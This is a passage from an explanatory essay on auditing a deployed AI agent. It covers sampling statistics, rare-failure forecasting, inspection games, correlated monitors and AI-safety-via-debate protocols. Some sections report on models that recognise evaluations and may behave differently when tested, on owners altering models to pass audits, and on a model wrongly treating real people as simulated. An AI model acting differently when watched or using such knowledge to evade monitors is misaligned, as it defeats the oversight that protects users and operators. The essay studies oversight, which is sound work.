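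A sequential test would let the company continue. Each clean session multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, the probability of a clean session at the hoped-for violation rate divided by its probability at the tolerable rate. Each violation divides the score by ten. At 95% confidence, the agent passes when the score reaches 20, which takes 3,327 sessions if all are clean. Each violation adds about 2,560 more. The company could instead check a fixed sample of about 4,740 sessions and allow up to one violation, a test this agent would pass 92% of the time. The sequential test needs fewer checks than the fixed sample if no violation turns up and more if one does.

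Sequential testing saves the most checks when an agent is bad. If one session in a hundred contains a violation, the first appears after about a hundred checks on average, and the company can then start repairing the agent instead of finishing the sample. For a good agent, no method can avoid checking the 3/p clean sessions. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations, but they were testing whether a system performs below a target on some sizeable group of inputs. Twenty clean sessions are compatible with a violation rate of up to 14%.

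### Dividing the sessions into groups

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. This can save a lot of work if the auditor knows where violations can occur. Suppose the company is auditing only its rule against sending a file without approval, which the agent can break only in the 2% of sessions where it sends one. If there are ten violations in a million sessions, all ten are among the 20,000 where the agent sends a file, so the auditor can check 26% of those, about 5,200 sessions, instead of 259,000.

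The saving depends on identifying the group correctly. IAASA stresses that results from one stratum apply only to that stratum, so if the agent can also send files in ways the software doesn't log, the company needs separate evidence about those sessions. Stratification raises the cost if the company wants a conclusion about each group. At a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000, equal assurance for each of ten languages takes ten samples of 2,995 sessions each.

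Often the auditor knows only that violations are more likely in some sessions than in others. Veterinary epidemiologists face the same problem when they sample animals to show that a disease is absent, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) lists methods that account for each group's relative risk. If a tenth of the sessions contain half the violations, the rate in that tenth is five times the average, and a sample drawn only from it can be a fifth as large. But if violations are spread evenly, this smaller sample gives 45% confidence instead of 95%. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some audits by signs of risk but to select a portion at random or by stratified sampling, so that trends can be tracked meaningfully.

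### When the checker misses violations

The formulas so far assume that a reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer recognises only a share q, a random session leads to a finding with probability qp, and the sample size becomes:

s = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − qp), or about 3/(qp)

If the tolerable violation rate is 1 in 100,000, a reviewer who recognises 80% of violations has to check about 374,000 sessions, and one who recognises 50% has to check about 599,000.

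When the number of violations is fixed, the share of sessions to check is also divided by q. With ten violations and a q of 80%, the share rises from 26% to 32%. With one violation, it would be 119%, which is impossible. Even if this reviewer read every session, they would have only an 80% chance of finding the violation.

Dividing by q works only if every violation has a similar chance of being recognised. If reviewers always miss one kind, such as errors in a language they can't read, a larger sample won't reveal it. Discovery sampling also stops at the first apparent violation, so someone has to confirm that it isn't a false alarm.

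### Random selection and a stable process

In a random sample, each session has a known probability of selection. IAASA doesn't count haphazard selection, in which auditors choose items without a system, as statistical sampling, even if they try to avoid bias. Taking every fiftieth item is acceptable only if the population has no pattern that repeats at the same interval.

Sampling sessions in groups also weakens the evidence when the sessions in each group are similar. If the company selects 1,000 customers and reads 20 sessions from each, many of those sessions will involve similar tasks. Stevenson corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items taken from each group and ρ measures how alike items in the same group are. With b = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the company would need nearly twice as many sessions as if it had sampled them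 individually.

Election officials can count far more ballots than necessary when they audit whole batches. Georgia officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards in their 2022 audit, and Stark (2023) estimates that his method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300.

A random sample from yesterday's log supports a conclusion about yesterday, even if the agent changed at noon. The conclusion extends to tomorrow only if the agent, its tools and its users stay the same, and the agent behaves no differently when someone is checking.

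If nothing changes for a month, the company can spread its 299,572 checks over 30 days, which takes about 10,000 checks, or 208 reviewer shifts, a day. The result is an average for the month, which can hide a recent change. If violations rose to 1 in 10,000 sessions on the last day, that day would add only 100 violations to the month's total, or 1 per 300,000 of its 30 million sessions.

### Why a new version restarts the count

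A new model version may break rules that the old one followed, even if it is better on average. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of two model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that results changed reliably on 21% of benchmark items after a minor update and on 28% after a change of generation. Some items improved and others got worse, so most of the changes did not show in the higher average score. Larger models may change less, but the company can't assume so.

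*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much an old system's record can contribute. If the old system's failure probability is p and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, the record supports only the old figure, p. If the assessor's confidence that it is no worse is c, the expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − (1 − p)c. With p at 1 in 100,000 and c at 99%, this is about 1 in 100, because there is a 1% chance that the new system is worse, and a worse system could fail every time. A few clean sessions from the new system would make constant failure unlikely, but the old record can't replace the new sample.

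Software can help decide which sessions to inspect first. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the same requests through consecutive versions of a system and measuring how often the type of outcome changes, for instance from answering to handing the request to a person. Reviewers can then start with the requests whose outcome changed. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when both versions answer, so it has to be combined with checks of correctness.

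At a fixed tolerable rate, the yearly cost therefore depends on how many versions the company releases. If the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000, each version takes about 300,000 checks, so twelve versions a year take about 3.6 million. Changes to the agent's tools or instructions can also require a new sample.

An update to an AI checker also weakens the old evidence, because it can change the share of violations the checker recognises. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays. Severity shifted in all five comparisons, and the agreement score clearly changed in four, improving in two and worsening in two. The company has to measure q again before using an updated checker in the formula.

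## When does sampling fail?

Even a large sample with no violations can mislead the company. The sample sizes worked out so far are enough only if the company can accept the violations nobody reads and the tolerable rate is high enough to test. The agent must also behave the same whether or not anyone checks it, and its clean sessions must be evidence about its other sessions.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

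Suppose reviewers read a random 1% of finished sessions, and a new fault makes the agent give some customers the wrong opening time. On average, reviewers first see the fault the hundredth time it occurs. If each wrong answer costs €1, the company loses about €100 before it can correct the agent. The expected loss is the cost of one mistake divided by the share of sessions reviewed, and V doesn't affect it. If the fault instead deletes a customer's records, and each deletion costs €1 million, the company loses about €100 million under the same plan. Even if reviewers read every finished session, the company would lose €1 million, because they would find the first deletion only after it had happened.

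*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) treats low-stakes situations as a research problem of their own. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when no handful of decisions can do much harm. What counts is then how well the system behaves on average, over a stretch of time much longer than its developers need to gather new data and retrain it. When customers start making new kinds of requests, the agent may handle them badly for a while, but those mistakes do little harm and retraining on the requests corrects it. Nobody therefore has to anticipate the difficult cases.

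Christiano's formal version compares an AI system with an aligned one over T decisions. Any one decision can matter by at most ρ, and the system learns from each decision after a delay of k decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss within the order of ρk√T. If the company retrains its agent every night, we can count a day's sessions as one decision, so k is 1 and ρ is the most damage that one day's sessions could do. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the total loss is then 10ρ over 100 days and 100ρ over 10,000 days, so the bound on the average daily loss falls from a tenth of ρ to a hundredth. But if a single day could ruin the company, the bound gives no useful protection, because ρ alone is more than the company can lose.

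Random sampling fits this scheme because training needs only an unbiased estimate of how good the agent's actions are. A smaller sample makes the estimate noisier and slows learning.

Christiano acknowledges gaps in this argument. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex loss functions, roughly those with a single valley, but the loss functions of neural networks aren't convex. He expects something similar to hold for them on heuristic grounds. He also warns that a low-stakes situation can still be unsafe, because things could get worse through many small steps, none of which people understand. The company can leave most low-stakes sessions unread, but its reviewers still need to be able to judge the ones they read.

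A company can make some actions low-stakes by making them reversible. If it keeps deleted files for 30 days, reviewers who check only a sample of actions have time to find the fault and restore the files. If the agent can publish a secret or transfer money irrevocably, the company needs to check every attempt before it takes effect. The cost of those checks grows with the number of attempts.

### Failures too rare to test for

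A common target for critical airliner systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the 3/p rule for clean samples, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods can't establish such reliability. It also finds that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, still require too much testing.

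*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that a record without failures is weak evidence that a system will keep running without them. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After one year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only 50%, and it takes 99 years without a failure to raise the chance of another to 99%.

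If the company's reviewers read 300,000 sessions and find no violations, there is a 23% chance that the next million will all be clean. To raise that chance to 99%, they would have to read 99 million sessions and find no violations. If the tolerable rate were one violation per billion sessions, they would have to read three billion, which is more than eight years of the company's traffic and would take 62.5 million reviewer shifts.

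### Forecasting from a small test

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was good or bad, which discards information about near misses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) recovers some of this information by measuring the chance of a harmful answer, called the elicitation probability, for each query in a small set. It then extrapolates to the most dangerous query that a much larger set would contain.

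Jones and colleagues extrapolate using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

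In a made-up example, the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand has one of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or by a third. On the fitted line, it falls by a third again with every tenfold increase in n:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
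| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Each of the thousand test queries would be unlikely to produce a harmful answer if asked once, but a million queries would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 15 tries. Risk can also build up without any especially dangerous query. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

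Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using at most 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000. Its forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Its average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the simpler method's in 72%. With 1,000 test queries, the Gumbel method's forecasts of how often queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 6, and the simpler method's by a factor of about 10,000.

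These forecasts are useful for a release decision but much less certain than estimates from a sample of real traffic. The line is fitted to ten points, so a different test set can give a different answer. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, which the company would already reach by using 1,000 test queries to forecast one day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries resemble the test queries, an assumption that fails if users adapt to the model or find new uses for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach, using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast risk in the other 70%. The set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 original queries, so the experiment is a weaker test of forecasts about new subjects.

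Measuring elicitation probabilities can take a lot of computation. If only one exact answer counts as harmful, the tester can calculate its probability from the model's word probabilities in a single pass. But the tester has to generate answers repeatedly if many wordings count. In one such experiment, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. That is at least a million answers, and the company's agent has a million sessions a day.

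### Estimating a probability without seeing the event

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare event without sampling it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small models would output a particular token when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one occurrence. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input.

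Importance sampling methods make a rare event more common and then correct for the change. Suppose a model fails only on a certain rare word. A tester could make the word 10,000 times as common and count each failure as 1/10,000 of a failure. If 10 out of 1,000 runs then fail, the estimated probability is one in a million. These methods require finding inputs that cause the failure.

The other family of methods can estimate the risk of an event that never appears in the sample. It works like estimating the risk of a flood from separate records of tides and waves. The sea may never have come over the wall in 1,000 days, but pairing every tide with every wave gives a million combinations, and some of them may be high enough. Wu and Hilton similarly split a model's internal activations into two parts and recombined them, turning 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate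 is reliable only if the parts are independent. If storms bring high tides and high waves together, pairing them as if they were independent underestimates the risk of a flood.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling must fail when nobody can find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate the chance of that code by treating the output as random.

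*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both families of methods. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know. Recombining activations mostly gave estimates that were too high, because the two parts were uncorrelated but not independent. Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the probability in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous one, and a sampler can estimate each step's probability from far fewer observations. Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted for much more, because it mostly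 overestimated.

ARC's main goal since 2025 has been to outperform random sampling, as it explains in *Competing with sampling*. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it reports doing so for wide networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network's layers without running the network on any particular input. If this worked for a trained agent, the cost would depend on M instead of on V or the rarity of the event. That is still far off. Wu and Hilton's largest model had four layers, and they estimated the probability of single tokens after short random inputs. The company needs estimates for whole sessions of 50,000 tokens.

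### When the audited party responds to the audit

The formulas for random samples treat violations like faulty light bulbs, which don't care whether anyone tests them. A taxpayer does care, and so might an AI system that can reason about being caught. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which an auditor decides whether to check and the other party decides whether to violate a rule. The payoffs here are invented:

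| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | Auditor −1, agent 0 | Auditor −1, agent −9 |
| Auditor doesn't check | Auditor 0, agent 0 | Auditor −20, agent +1 |

The auditor loses 1 by checking, and a check always catches a violation in time. If a violation goes undetected, the auditor loses 20 and the agent gains 1. If it is detected, the agent loses 9. When the auditor checks with probability a, the agent's expected payoff from violating is (1 − a)·1 − a·9 = 1 − 10a, which is negative once a exceeds 10%. If the agent gains g from an undetected violation and loses L from a detected one, the threshold is g/(g + L).

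If the auditor can't commit to a rate, the only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random, because always checking is wasteful when the agent complies and never checking invites violations. The auditor checks 10% of the time, and the agent violates 5% of the time. At that violation rate, the auditor expects to lose 20 × 5% = 1 by skipping a check, the same as it loses by checking. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 would reduce checking to 1% but leave violations at 5%. An auditor who publicly commits to checking 11% of the time does better, because violating then leaves the agent worse off on average.

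A sample large enough to measure the violation rate can be far too small to deter violations. Deterrence requires reviewing a fixed share of sessions, so its cost grows in proportion to V. At a million sessions a day, reviewing 10% means reviewing 100,000 sessions, which takes about 2,080 shifts a day. A fixed sample of 2,995 sessions, enough to test a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000, would deter violations at that volume only if the penalty were more than 333 times the gain. At 100 million sessions a day, the penalty would have to be about 33,000 times the gain.

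It isn't obvious what would count as a penalty for an AI system. A fine gives the firm that supplies the agent a reason to improve it. During reinforcement learning, a penalty is a low score, and training makes behaviour with a low average score less common. If graders check more than g/(g + L) of the episodes, violating scores worse on average than complying, so the threshold applies even if the model has no feelings about being caught. After training, the model's parameters usually stay fixed, so a penalty can affect its choices only if it reasons about consequences such as retraining or shutdown and has goals that those consequences would harm. The company can't set that penalty the way a tax authority sets a fine, so it has no reliable way to calculate the audit rate that would deter a deployed agent.

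### Clever questions and capable models

*Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) studies whether an auditor can save work by choosing test questions cleverly when the model's owner can change the model in response. The auditor wants to estimate a property of the whole model, such as whether it approves men and women for loans at the same rate. The owner must keep the model's answers to the auditor's questions the same but can alter the model in any other way.

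Suppose the model approves everyone whose income is above some threshold. The auditor can ask about the middle of the income range, then about the middle of the half that must contain the threshold, and so on. Ten questions locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the range, and the owner can't change the model much without contradicting an answer. But if the model can memorise a separate answer for every applicant, ten answers don't constrain the eleventh. Godinot and colleagues proved that for models able to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling. In their experiments with common types of model, the more capacity a model had to fit arbitrary data, the harder it was to audit robustly.

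Model size therefore affects auditing in a way that the sample-size formula doesn't show. A larger M doesn't increase the size of a random sample, but the extra capacity can eliminate the savings from more efficient methods. Random sampling from the company's logs also has an advantage over test questions, because the sessions are over before the auditor selects them. If nobody can alter the logs, neither the agent nor its supplier can adapt those sessions to the selection.

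A model that recognises a pre-release test may behave differently in it than it would after release. In 96% of runs in one such test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Good behaviour in that test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves in live traffic. But the figure doesn't show that the model behaves worse with real users, or that it could tell which live sessions a reviewer will read.

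A model can also suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, in which Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to do so.

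A model can also wrongly suspect that a situation is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, often concluded without a valid reason that real people were part of a simulation. If a live agent makes this mistake, it may cause harm that it would otherwise have avoided. A random sample of live sessions would include such cases, whereas the same behaviour would look harmless in a laboratory test where the people really are simulated.

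### Sessions that fail together

The company's million sessions all use the same model, and many share a system prompt, the standing instructions a business customer gives the agent. Agents may also read one another's messages, so one wrong instruction can spread to thousands of sessions. Violations can therefore cluster. For example, all four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) happened in tests built by the same partner.

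A simple random sample of yesterday's log is still valid evidence about yesterday when violations are clustered, even if they all came from a single prompt. Clustering becomes a problem when the company uses the sample to predict sessions with new prompts. A thousand clean sessions with one prompt may be little more informative about other prompts than a single session.

Stevenson's design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, gives a rough correction if the groups are now prompts instead of customers. (This ρ is unrelated to Christiano's.) Suppose the company has reviewed 300,000 clean sessions, 1,000 for each of 300 prompts. Dividing 300,000 by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and 3 divided by that gives the lowest violation rate the company can rule out for new prompts:

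| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Lowest rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 27,300 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 5,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, a prompt either always leads to a violation or never does, so the company has effectively run only 300 independent tests. Even a ρ of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in practice, shrinks the effective sample by a factor of eleven. Reviewing more sessions for the same prompts barely helps. With a ρ of 0.05, the effective sample could never exceed 6,000, or 20 per prompt, however many sessions reviewers read. Reading 100 sessions for each of 3,000 prompts would take the same time as reading 1,000 for each of 300, and would give an effective sample of about 50,000.

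Violations can also cluster in time. An average of ten a day could mean ten every day, or 10,000 on one day in a thousand. In the second case, a month of daily audits has only a 3% chance of including the bad day. An audit on that day would probably find the problem, since 1% of sessions would contain a violation, but the harm would come all at once.

The same problem affects a company that relies on two monitors to cover each other's mistakes. If each misses 10% of violations and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, perhaps because both are built on the same language model, both miss 5.5%. Engineers once hoped to make software ultra-reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can show that such versions fail independently at the required level. Similarly,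 to show that two monitors together miss at most 1 violation in 10,000, the company would have to test them on about 30,000 known violations without a joint miss, as many as if the pair were a single monitor. At ten real incidents a day, collecting that many would take about eight years.

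## Does debate keep human effort small as tasks grow?

We calculated the sample sizes so far by assuming that a reviewer can judge any session in ten minutes. Debate is a proposed method for sessions that are too long or too difficult to judge that quickly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a human judge settles only their final point of disagreement.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in a zero-sum game. Both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare all the merits of the two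 places, because each side puts forward only its strongest reply. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### A debate over a long calculation

Irving and colleagues illustrate the saving with a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 173 primes below 1,024. The true number is 172, because Alice has wrongly included 1,001, which is 7 × 143. The judge asks Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way:

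| Splits so far | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 5 | 992 to 1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 1,000 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, the only question left is whether 1,001 is prime. The judge finds that it is divisible by 7, so Bob wins. The judge has checked ten additions and one number instead of 1,024 numbers. If Alice had started with the right count and split it honestly, Bob would have found no wrong half.

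Doubling the range adds one split. A range a million times as large adds about 20, since 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million, and a dispute about the primes below a billion takes about 30 splits. Splitting the range doesn't reduce the debaters' work, because Bob needs the correct count for every half to know which one is wrong.

### From unlimited debaters to affordable ones

Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Without debaters, the same judge can decide only problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computation, while the judge's work grows polynomially with the length of the question. A polynomial amount of work can still be far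 too much for a person, as the billion triples in the email query would be.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the debaters' work too. Their task has T steps, some of which need human judgement, such as checking the passages of a long contract. One debater writes out every step, the other names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. An honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, which isn't much more than doing the task. It can beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

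People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also treats human judgement as probabilistic. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice might exclude one study and claim that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters consider the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings grows with K<sup>2</sup>, where K measures how much the final result can change when the probabilities behind the human answers change slightly. If K is constant, the number of ratings doesn't depend on the number of steps, T. But in a task of 10,000 steps, K could be as high as about 10,000, and K<sup>2</sup> would be 100 million. The method saves human effort only if K is well below √T, which is 100 for this task.

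Even a constant number of ratings can be very large. When K is 1, the figures in the published protocol come to about 20 million ratings of a single disputed step, though a tighter analysis might reduce that.

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out the whole argument. In the prime-counting debate, Alice gave details only for the parts in dispute, but that approach has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one range contains a factor. But finding which one may take more computing power than he has, so he can lose the debate despite being right.

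In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) solve this by changing Bob's task. Bob now estimates the probability that each part of the claim is true, and Alice has to say which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If one part in ten is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks, Bob's estimate will probably be off by only 10 percentage points. After a second split of the same kind, it will be off by 1 point, so Alice gains very little from hiding the flaw.

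A person still answers only one question at the end of each debate, and Bob does the extra computation. The number of calls he makes to Alice's strategy includes a factor of q·2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 128 for two parts and about 10 billion for ten, so the protocol is practical only if q stays small.

The argument must also be stable, meaning a few small errors can't overturn it. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and 60 out of 90 do. Errors in 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would overturn the majority, so the stability parameter ρ is 4. If the claim needed all 60 to be sound, a single flawed study would overturn it, and ρ would be 60. The protocol rejects an argument that is too unstable, even if its conclusion is true. The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the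 main theorem.

### How much does the judge have to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work directly. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect, in the question and the debate transcript together, to reach the right decision every time. The paper proves that this number grows only logarithmically with the question's length for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of extra advice, which can depend on the question's length but not its content.

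The proof uses a debate about a circuit of s logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log<sub>2</sub> s bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. The judge reads 23 bits in total for a circuit of about a million gates and 43 for one a million times as large. No debate can do much better on a question whose answer depends on all of its n bits, because the judge has to read at least log<sub>2</sub> n bits.

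Brown-Cohen and colleagues' lower bound for a million-bit question is around 20 queries, which they say is enough however complex the problem is. But their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that would check the debate. If that circuit has n<sup>3</sup> gates, where n is the question's length in bits, the upper bound is 63 queries.

The logarithm applies only to the judge. Alice's transcript has an entry for every gate, and the theorem again allows the debaters unlimited computation. Bits are also a poor measure of human time, because a person can check a logic gate in seconds but may need ten minutes to decide whether one sentence misleads a customer. The 2026 paper lists human judgement and debaters with limited computing power among its open problems.

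Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) address both in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, and the cost in their setting is higher than logarithmic. Alice splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If the result depends too delicately on individual parts, Bob can point this out and win. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. Bob doesn't need to know which part is false. If Alice wrongly claims that two-thirds of the studies support a conclusion, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supportive must be misclassified, so a random pick from those finds a misclassified study at least a quarter of the time.

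If those parts have to be split again, the chance of reaching a false statement falls by another factor of four at each level. With 99 parts in each split and ρ equal to 4, the numbers are:

| Levels | Parts at the lowest level | Chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
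| 4 | 96,059,601 | 1 in 256 | 766 |

Each run ends with one human judgement. At ten minutes each, 191 judgements take about 32 hours, far less than judging 970,299 parts would take. But making the task a million times larger multiplies the number of runs by about 64, whereas the same increase added only 20 bits in the circuit debate.

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of questions about human judgement must grow at least as fast as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of levels. The proof assumes that a protocol can obtain human judgements but can't use any knowledge of how people arrive at them. The bound applies to the total of Bob's questions and the judge's, so Bob can save people's time by predicting their answers. In the extreme case, the AI systems examine all 970,299 parts and ask a person only one question.

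### Three assumptions about the debate

The guarantees depend on a capable opponent, because false claims may go unchallenged if Bob is much weaker than Alice. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that real systems may not be equally able and that both may be untruthful. Their alternative uses a single AI system, which proves its answer to the checker. It works if the result would stay the same with a small share ε of the human judgements wrong. In the version with the fewest questions, the checker asks on the order of 1/ε. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the judgements, that is about 100 questions, up to a constant factor, however long the computation is. No single-system method of this kind can work for every computation, because some results change if even one judgement is wrong.

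The person who settles the last step also has to be reliable. A majority vote can correct occasional errors, but extra judges, like extra monitors, help much less if they all tend to make the same mistake. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style could cause shared mistakes. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence. These styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study included only debates in which the style changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

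Finally, the debaters have to be able to narrow the dispute to something small. That is easy for a rule against deleting a file without approval, because they can point to the deletion and the messages before it. It is harder when the question is whether the agent misled a customer over a long conversation. Every sentence may be true, and the misleading impression may come from what the agent emphasised and left out. The judge would then have to read much of the conversation.

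### What experiments have found

Irving and colleagues ran the first small test in 2018. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, received only the pixels they revealed. The judge was right 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose six pixels, compared with 59.4% when six pixels were chosen at random.

Two studies from 2024 tested debates between language models. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped weaker judges find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The difference in results suggests that debaters helped partly by quoting evidence the judge lacked, which is easier than helping someone reason about evidence they already have. Both groups compared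 debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that sees everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no measurable effect in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections.

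Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This makes debate less work to run, but it also means the gains didn't come from narrowing a dispute over many rounds, which is how debate saves human effort in the theorems.

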